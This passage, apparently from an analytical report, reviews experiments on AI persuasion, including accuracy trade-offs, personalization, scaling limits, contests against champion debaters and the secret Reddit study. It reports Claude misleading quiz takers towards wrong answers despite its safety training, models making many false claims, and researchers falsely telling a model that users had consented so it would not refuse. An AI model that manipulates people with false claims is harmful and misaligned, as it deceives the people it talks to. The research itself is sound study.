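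- With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.
- GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an accuracy rate about 12.5 percentage points below that of the August 2024 version.
- The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

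Newer and larger models were not reliably more truthful. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about 13 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect didn't rise. The second test is weak, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

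*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with several universities, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. This would explain why accuracy falls even if false claims don't themselves make a model more persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models' claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness seems avoidable. A model that could look up its facts might avoid much of it.

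### Personalization

Personalization means fitting the message to what the persuader knows about the individual listener. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. In the first experiment, they gave the model the participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, ideology and party. In the second and third experiments, they also gave all of this information to the reward model.

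Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without it, and no version added more than 1 point. But the models in the comparison group could still read and respond to what participants wrote, so the experiments measure only the value of having information about someone before the conversation starts, not of adapting to them during it.

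The small gain agrees with an earlier experiment on static messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 Americans in July 2023. Microtargeting means tailoring campaign messages to small groups or individuals using data about them. One group read messages tailored to between one and nine of their actual traits, such as age, occupation and party. Another read messages tailored to traits they didn't have, and a third read a generic message.

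The generic message moved opinion by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be chance, as could the difference between the two tailored messages. Giving GPT-4 more traits to tailor to made no clear difference. On one of the four issues, sanctions on China, tailoring made the message less persuasive, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for the generic message.

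Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best arguments may be about the issue rather than the listener, GPT-4 may have wrong ideas about what particular groups believe, or it may reduce people to stereotypes that put them off. Their experiment was also too small to detect a gain as small as the 0.43 points that the UK experiments later found. A rough calculation from the reported significance level gives a range of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the advantage of tailoring.

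Other researchers think personalization is much more powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues count among them Sandra Matz and colleagues, who wrote *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), and Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, who warn in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) that AI could become a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input. Simchon and colleagues studied advertisements matched to personality rather than demographic traits, which may partly explain the disagreement. Jacob Teeny and Matz objected that the GPT-4 experiment couldn't show that personalization fails. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected future experiments to find some advantage from personalization.

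Personal data can help only if different messages work best on different people. The small gain in the UK suggests that people differ little in which messages persuade them, at least in ways a short questionnaire can capture. An AI system that had read a minister's emails and past decisions would know far more than these models did, such as which objection was keeping her from signing. None of these experiments tested that kind of personalization, so they are weak evidence against it.

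### Conversation, and what is left after a month

Conversation was one of the more effective ways to increase persuasion, adding 2.9 to 3.6 points to the effect of a static message. But this advantage had almost disappeared a month after the first round of conversations. By then, the effect of a seven-turn conversation had fallen to 3.2 points, 36% of its original size, while the effect of a 200-word static message had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.0.

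The one-month estimates are uncertain, and conversations might still have been a point or two ahead of static messages, but their effect declined significantly more steeply. Same-day results therefore overstate the advantage of conversation for someone who needs a lasting change of mind. The decline matters less to someone who only needs an immediate decision, such as a signature that afternoon.

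### All the levers at once

Someone serious about persuading people would combine every available method. To estimate how well that would work, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of model, post-training, prompt and personalization would be. They selected the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, making each prediction without using that conversation's own result. They then looked at how far opinions had moved in those conversations.

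The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points for the average conversation. Among participants who had disagreed with the position at the start, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. Opponents have more room to move on a 0–100 scale, which probably explains part of the difference. An opponent who started at 25 would on average have ended at about 51, which is roughly neutral.

These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation.

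The 15.9 points are close to the sum of the model's and the prompt's separate effects. The most persuasive model, the March 2025 GPT-4o with the reward model, had an effect of 12.7 points averaged over all eight prompts. In the third experiment, the information prompt did about 3 points better than the average prompt, which brings the total to about 15.7. If listeners had been near the limit of how far they could be persuaded, combining the model and the prompt should have produced less than the sum of their separate gains.

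### Whether diminishing returns imply a ceiling

The claim that AI persuasion is approaching a ceiling is based largely on research on static messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) described an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from larger models. The version published in the journal PNAS, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), drops "law" from the title. It says there may soon be an "effective ceiling" and limits this claim to people who read a single message.

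In that experiment, 25,982 Americans read one of 720 messages written by 24 models, a message written by a human, or nothing. The researchers measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the parameter count went with another 1.26 points, or about 2.9 points for ten times as many parameters.

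That is a steeper slope than in the UK conversations, but much of it seems to arise because very small models struggle to do the task at all. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages from 0 to 3 for whether they were readable, on topic and on the right side of the issue. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for this score, model size was no longer statistically significantly associated with persuasion. The frontier models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, already had perfect scores but were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

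If coherence is the reason larger models did better, size should help much less once a model can write a clear, relevant argument. The UK data show a similar pattern. The gain per tenfold increase in compute was about 3.1 points between the smallest open model and one with 7 billion parameters, and about 1.4 points between that model and the largest Llama model. But this comparison uses only three models, and a flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line.

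Forecasts for larger models depend a lot on which curve is fitted to the data. The curve that best fitted the results for single messages levels off, and it implies that a model ten times larger than the assumed size of the frontier models would gain less than 1 point. A power law, which keeps rising, implies that larger models might gain as much as 5 points. The two curves did about equally well when the researchers used them to predict a model they had left out, with average errors of 1.40 for the first curve and 1.51 for the power law. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish over the range of sizes it tested, but much weaker evidence about larger models.

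A logarithmic curve, like the one in the UK experiments, has no ceiling. But at 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, another 10 points would take about two million times as much compute. If the trend holds, this rules out large gains from size alone, though it doesn't establish a maximum level of persuasion. The curve must eventually level off because the scale runs only from 0 to 100, but an average effect of 10 points is too far from that limit to show where.

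The slope also applies only when size alone changes. In the formula for the UK experiments, more compute raises the logarithm, while better post-training or a better prompt can raise the constant a. The two versions of GPT-4o are plotted at the same compute but differ by 3.5 points. A small b therefore doesn't limit how much post-training or prompting can raise a. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling for single messages at about 12 points but noted that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

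If the limit came from the listeners themselves, anything that makes models more persuasive should help less when a model is already close to that limit. The reward model did help frontier models less than it helped the Llama models, which fits this explanation. But in the third experiment, it added 1.3 points for GPT-4.5 and 1.0 for the newer GPT-4o, the two most persuasive models, compared with 0.6 for Grok-3 and 0.3 for the older GPT-4o. The margins of error are too wide to rank the four gains with confidence, but these results show no sign that the most persuasive models had reached such a limit.

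## AI against human persuaders

Most of the experiments so far compare models with each other, with a control group or with a fixed text or video. A contest between a model and a live human persuader is harder to set up, and the result depends heavily on who the human is. Since 2023, researchers have tested models against increasingly strong opponents: ordinary members of an online panel, then panel members with a cash incentive, and then champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

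### Project Debater

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to stage a live debate against a champion. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system as four components rather than a single language model. One searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, and another drew on a library of general arguments that people had written or edited. A third compared the opponent's speech with a list of predicted claims and picked rebuttals. The last arranged the material into speeches.

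In February 2019 Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world debating championships, in a debate on whether to subsidise preschool. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won. Natarajan won, but the scoring favoured him. Project Debater argued for subsidies, which 79% of the audience already supported before the debate, so it could win over at most another 21%, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%.

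IBM also ran a larger evaluation on 78 topics. Raters read opening speeches without knowing who or what had produced them, and scored each one from 1 to 5. Project Debater did much better than other automatic systems, including one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It came close to expert human debaters but scored significantly lower. Slonim told Scientific American, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that its results were still "somewhat inferior on average" to those of the experts. The raters judged how good each speech was, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds.

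Project Debater did best on topics where it had a lot of material. On a separate set of 36 topics, its speeches averaged 1,496 words in the highest-scoring debates and 793 in the lowest-scoring ones. Modern language models can write at length about almost any topic. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 participants, GPT-4's written messages on US political issues were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

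### GPT-4 in live debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran online debates between December 2023 and April 2024. Each of the 900 American participants spent ten minutes debating a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics fell into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them were, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

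Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The main results are changes in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent, compared with debates between two people without personal data:

- GPT-4 with personal data: 81.2% higher odds (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%)
- GPT-4 without personal data: 21.9% higher (−16.2% to 77.3%)
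- a human with personal data: 15.7% lower (−42.2% to 23.0%)

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An 81.2% increase turns even odds into odds of 1.81 to 1, a probability of 64.4%. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a human did, or 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

Only GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than a human. The paper originally reported that it was also significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without the data, but this result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. The corrected trial is weak evidence that personalization makes AI much more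 persuasive, although people have often cited it for that claim. In the much larger UK experiments, the gain was under half a point.

This trial is hard to compare with the others because participants had to argue a side themselves, and arguing for something tends to make people believe it more. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants moved on average towards the side they were assigned. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore be that it stopped people from persuading themselves.

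The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the humans wrote more than it did. Later models that beat humans by a wide margin wrote several times as much as their opponents, so the limit on length may explain why GPT-4 without personal data had no clear lead in this study.

Salvi and colleagues list four limitations of their study. Humans often had to defend positions they didn't hold, although the results changed little when the researchers controlled for this. The debates followed a rigid structure, the time limits may have hurt the human persuaders, and all participants came from a paid online panel. About three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. People who thought they were debating an AI agreed more with their opponent, but they may have guessed this because the opponent's arguments were good.

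### Paid persuaders and wrong answers

The human debaters in that trial earned the same fee whether or not they persuaded anyone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and future events. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones.

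Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted during each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, who earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The persuader, whether human or AI, was randomly assigned to promote either the right answer or a wrong one. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

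Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude tried to persuade them and 59.9% of the time when a human did. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when the promoted answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong. These rates include people who would have chosen the promoted answer anyway, so it is more useful to compare accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Accuracy when steered towards the right answer | Accuracy when steered towards the wrong answer |
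|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the persuasion rate. Without a persuader, 29.8% of answers were wrong. When Claude argued for the right answer, it reduced this by 12.2 points, correcting about 41% of the wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer, it reduced the share of correct answers from 70.2% by 15.1 points, overturning about 22% of them. Human persuaders corrected about 26% of wrong answers and overturned about 11% of correct ones. Both were better at leading people to the truth than away from it, but Claude was about twice as good as humans at misleading people. When Claude argued for answers it had been told were wrong, it was manipulating people rather than persuading them, and its safety training did not prevent this.

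Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude promoted the wrong answer. After quiz takers had firmly rejected one of its wrong answers, they complied with it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders lost no credibility in the same situation. This analysis was exploratory, and quiz takers who reject a wrong answer may be more sceptical in general. Still, it suggests that people who deal with an AI repeatedly, and can check some of what it tells them, may learn to trust it less.

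Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, which suggests that many of the humans made little effort even with money at stake. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". In a statistical analysis, these words accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead, although some of that effect may be due to other features of its writing.

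In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the advantage over humans was smaller. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3% on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when promoting wrong answers (34.7% to 28.2%). The human results came from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or DeepSeek.

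Liu and colleagues point out that quiz takers had no particular reason to distrust their partner and lost little by changing an answer to a trivia question. A regulator who reverses a decision may have to explain it to colleagues and to the press.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), first released in June and revised in November, put AI against much stronger opponents. They cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Three of the four studies measured opinions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalise assisted suicide or ban social media for under-16s. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

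The weakest human group was 132 members of an online panel, who earned £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers held a tournament for 1,154 panel members, with four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The 87 winners who went on to face AI could earn up to £1,000 in prizes, plus a payment for each conversation that averaged about £8 and depended on how well they did relative to AI.

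All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted to argue the policy positions on which they expected to be most persuasive, and every other group used the same list. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

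The table gives each group's effect compared with the active control, and AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
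| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points across the three studies, more than 1.5 times as much as the debaters did before coaching. The last row compares the coached debaters with AI's result in that study alone, which was slightly higher.

AI was ahead on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began by disagreeing, at 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th, probably in part because supporters have less room to move. Knowledge of the issue made a smaller difference, with AI leading by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. The better-informed participants were still ordinary members of the public, so this is only a hint about experts, but there is no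 sign here that AI's lead disappears as people learn more.

Averages could hide a few exceptional humans, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect. The most persuasive person, a debater who had been coached, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two studies. They estimate that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI.

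That probability is less certain than it looks. The average layperson held about eight conversations and the average coached debater about 25, which is too few to measure one person's skill precisely. The method therefore pulls each estimate towards the group's average and assumes that skill follows a bell curve, which would make it underestimate the chance of finding an exceptionally persuasive person. The safer conclusion is that such people must be very uncommon among debaters and panel members.

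The canvassers did worse than the debaters and about as well as the amateurs who had won the tournament. They had held thousands of conversations, but for fundraising, which is a different job from arguing about policy in a chat window, and they had less practice with the platform. The result suggests that the experiment measures skill at typed argument, and that much of a canvasser's ability doesn't carry over.

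### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

After losing to AI, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. In two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed how much each of their earlier conversations had swayed the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

The debaters learned to argue more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. The gap between the debaters and the AI narrowed from 6.0 points in the first study to 4.1 in the second. The second study had no group of uncoached debaters, so extra practice or differences between the studies could explain some of the improvement.

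The same study also tested the AI with slower, shorter replies. Human debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write messages of about 54 words, while the AI had begun replying in under a second and written 294 words per message. The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply, with a target average of 51 words.

The waiting was easy to program, but the models didn't keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day:

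next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length to be matched, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If 40% of the conversations are complete and the model has averaged 60 words instead of 51, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51.

Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The normal AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. This is the best evidence that AI's advantage came from delivering more text in the same time, since the same models lost their whole lead once they had to write like people.

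Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of facts in the text is what matters. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much, and it seemed more human to them.

Across the human groups and AI models, claim density strongly predicted persuasive impact. A line fitted to the logarithm of the claim count accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). However, only four of the groups were human, and the groups that made more claims also tended to have more training. A fit to group averages is also weak evidence of how well the number of claims would predict the outcome of a single conversation.

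The relationship is logarithmic, so each additional claim adds less. At the 2025 experiments' rate of 0.30 points per claim, the AI would have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2.

The slowed AI's tie with the coached debaters fits the explanation less well, because the AI made more than twice as many claims. A 54% increase of about 1.6 claims implies that the debaters made between four and five per conversation. Humans may persuade more with each claim, perhaps because they choose claims better or connect them more closely to what the listener has written. When the researchers compared AI (including the slowed AI) and humans at equal numbers of claims, humans were 1.4 points ahead, though this could be chance.

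The test also changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. A person who waits a minute and a half for a short reply may lose interest whatever it contains. Testing one version of the AI that writes short messages instantly and another that writes long ones slowly would separate the two effects.

### Real donations

The fourth study measured donations rather than agreement. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. This was a favourable test for the canvassers because the firm's team had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve.

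Compared with the active control, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is clearly above zero, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The claim that AI was "nearly 3x more effective" is less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from about zero to 12.8 pence. Claude persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

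Participants then rated their partner on seven techniques that might lead people to donate, such as helping them form a concrete plan to give or making them expect regret if they didn't. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. Claude may have used every technique better, or people who were impressed by the conversation may have given it high marks for everything. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

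The donation result makes it less likely that AI's lead comes only from participants saying what they think researchers want to hear, since donating cost them money. But the most anyone could lose was a £1 bonus they had only just received. The canvassers had also spent their careers asking for donations in person, where people may find it harder to refuse.

### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back. By then, a median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two studies and about five since those in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. Participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus and could again donate some of it, but the conversations no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

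The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially, so the decline isn't peculiar to AI. This fits the 2025 experiments, in which less than half of the effect remained after a month. One conversation can apparently have a large effect on what someone says that day but very little on what they think the following year. With only 1.9 points left, AI's lasting advantage over a human is probably very small.

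Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, and AI could hold them far more cheaply than a person could. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. The quiz experiment gives some reason to expect trust to fall over repeated conversations, at least if people often catch the AI being wrong.

### What "superhuman" means here

Tadepalli cites this study in describing frontier models as superhuman at persuasion "on paper". The description is fair if it means that AI can give a stranger who has agreed to talk more relevant information per minute, in text, than a skilled human can. The slowed AI also matched champion debaters who had spent weeks preparing, so its arguments were good as well as plentiful. But the evidence doesn't show that AI persuades people by methods humans can't use or understand.

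*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, separates four levels of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans, and "genuinely superhuman". Its examples of the best humans include Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. On this scale, the 2026 results place AI above professionals at typed argument. World champion debaters win by convincing judges under formal rules, so they may not be the best at convincing a stranger in a chat.

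If AI's lead comes from speed, that lead should be smaller in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. A talking AI has to speak slowly enough for the listener to follow, so it would lose most of its advantage in the number of words it can produce. The debaters tied with the slowed AI, which suggests that a spoken contest might be close.

Other features of speech, such as rapport and the speaker's standing, could favour humans. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest any such advantage may be small. In those studies, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

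The chat platform probably also held the humans back. To stop them from using AI-written text, it disabled copying and pasting, and it didn't let them type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more than 54 words at a time. This difference matters for key decision-makers, because lobbyists usually try to convince a minister with a briefing paper that took weeks to write. Typing speed doesn't limit how many facts a human can put into such a paper, though AI can produce one much more cheaply.

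Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of people they tested. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better, and people who would not sign up for such conversations might respond differently. A £1 donation is also weak evidence about high-stakes decisions.

The persuaders and listeners in these experiments were also strangers. Messages from a friend or doctor can be unusually effective because of the existing relationship, so AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. A minister gets much of her advice from officials and colleagues she has worked with for years. To change her mind against their advice, an AI would have to be more convincing than people she trusts, which none of these experiments tested.

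## The unauthorized Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to persuade people who did not know they were in an experiment, unlike participants in controlled experiments, who know they are being studied and are mostly paid. The researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, from accounts that looked like ordinary users. They have stayed anonymous and decided not to publish their results, but their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did.

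### How r/ChangeMyView works

The forum has almost 4 million members. Someone posts an opinion with their reasons for it, and other users try to change their mind. Direct replies to the post must challenge at least one part of the opinion, but replies to those comments may agree with it. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider or modify their view, the poster awards it a delta by replying with a short code, and a program called DeltaBot records who earned it.

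Deltas are rare. *I understand your perspective* (2026) counts 7,254 delta-winning comments among 864,890 in discussions of social and political topics, or less than 1%. Deltas appeal to researchers because posters award them during ordinary discussion, without being asked to rate anything.

But a delta doesn't show how far the poster's view moved. In the Zurich abstract's example of a forum exchange, a poster argued that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more, and a commenter warned that unequal pay would breed resentment among teachers. The poster awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for raising overlooked factors, but may still have wanted unequal pay.

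This makes delta rates hard to compare with percentage-point effects. Suppose 18% of comments win a delta and nobody else moves. The average effect is 1.8 points if each delta marks a shift of 10 points on a 0–100 scale, but 10.8 points if each marks a shift of 60. Some people also change their minds a little without awarding a delta, and nobody surveyed the posters later to see whether the changes lasted.

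### How the researchers produced a comment

The process was largely automated:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with web search, screened new posts and excluded those that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because some of the models had no later training data.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and readability. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on earlier comments that won deltas.
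3. For the personalized condition, another model guessed those traits from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
4. The models wrote 16 draft replies. The generic and personalized drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
5. A model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament, which takes four rounds to reduce 16 drafts to one.
6. A researcher checked the comment for harmful or unethical content.
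7. A semi-automated account posted it after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, with the delays centred on about 15 minutes.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, in the prompt for guessing posters' traits, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. Neither claim was true, and the researchers presumably included them so that the model would not refuse.

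### Results

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts in the period the abstract covers. The researchers excluded those that had since been deleted, which left 478. The percentile ranks in the table compare each condition with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" are those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
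|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

Personalized comments did 1.2 points better than generic ones. The reported intervals imply about 160 posts in each condition, and a rough calculation puts the true difference between −7 and +10 points. The result is compatible with the small gain from personalization in controlled trials, but the experiment was too small to rule out a much larger gain.

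The community-aligned model probably did worse than the generic approach, by between 0.5 and 15 points, although the evidence is fairly weak. Imitating comments that had won deltas may teach a model the forum's style but not what made those comments convincing. The generic condition also used three models instead of one, so the fine-tuning may not be the cause of the difference.

The researchers wrote that the personalized comments' rank was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. That is a big extrapolation from a forum where posters can award a delta without committing to anything.

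### Were the comments three to six times as persuasive?

The ratio of three to six comes from dividing the rounded rates of 9% and 18% by 3%. With unrounded figures, it is 3.3 to 6.7. The experiment randomized only which kind of AI comment a post received, so the comparison with humans is observational. The gap could partly reflect differences in how and where humans comment.

One such difference is that each AI comment was the winner among 16 drafts, while the human baseline included every direct reply to a post, however little effort went into it. A fairer comparison would let people write several replies and post only the best, or would match the AI comments with human comments of similar length. This is less of a problem in the comparison with experts, since experienced users with many deltas presumably make more effort than the average commenter. But the researchers don't specify whether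 the experts' rates count only direct replies. If they also count follow-up comments, an expert who needed five comments to win each delta would score 20%, even if they won a delta in every discussion they joined.

The researchers did make some choices that favoured the humans. They counted a direct reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, even if someone else had earned it. They also report that the AI's lead held up when they accounted for how soon each comment followed the post. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that the comparison assumes other users weren't using AI to improve their arguments. If they were, the true human rate may be lower than 2.7%, and the AI's lead larger.

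The deleted posts are a bigger problem, because they made up 55% of the sample. Someone who regrets posting, or who dislikes the replies, may delete the post instead of awarding a delta. The 478 remaining posts would then overrepresent people who were enjoying the argument. The rates imply that about 70 comments on those posts won a delta. If no comments on deleted posts did, the overall rate was 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is about 2.4 times the human baseline. That comparison would understate the AI's advantage if the human baseline also left out deleted posts, which is unclear from the abstract.

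Posters on r/ChangeMyView have also invited people to challenge them, so the 17% and 18% rates may not carry over to people who haven't asked for counterarguments. A regulator, for example, has little reason to publicly credit a stranger with changing her mind. The invitation can't explain the AI's lead over human commenters, though, because both were replying to the same kind of people.

### Why the totals don't match the rates

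The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 deltas per hundred comments. This is about half the average rate in the abstract, where roughly 70 of 478 comments (15%) were successful.

The two figures cover different sets of comments. Subtracting the analysed comments leaves about 1,300 with 67 deltas, a rate of about 5%. Some were on posts that were later deleted. Others may have been invisible, because Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Shadowbanning hides an account's comments from everyone else without telling its owner, so the hidden comments couldn't earn deltas.

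These explanations still leave several hundred comments outside the 1,061 posts in the abstract. Follow-up replies can't account for many of them, because the comments released later include 1,532 in 1,515 different discussions. The accounts must have commented on at least 450 other posts. Some of these comments may have come after the researchers wrote the abstract, since the experiment was still running then. Others may date from an earlier phase, because the forum's moderators say the researchers changed their method partway through.

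Even the 7.7% rate is nearly three times the human baseline, so the researchers' choice of which posts to drop affects the size of the AI's lead but doesn't entirely explain it.

The shadowbans also qualify the researchers' suggestion that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. They base this on their finding that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Users may well have noticed nothing, but Reddit's software stopped most of the accounts. The software may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote, and a better-resourced operation might have avoided the bans.

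### Invented identities

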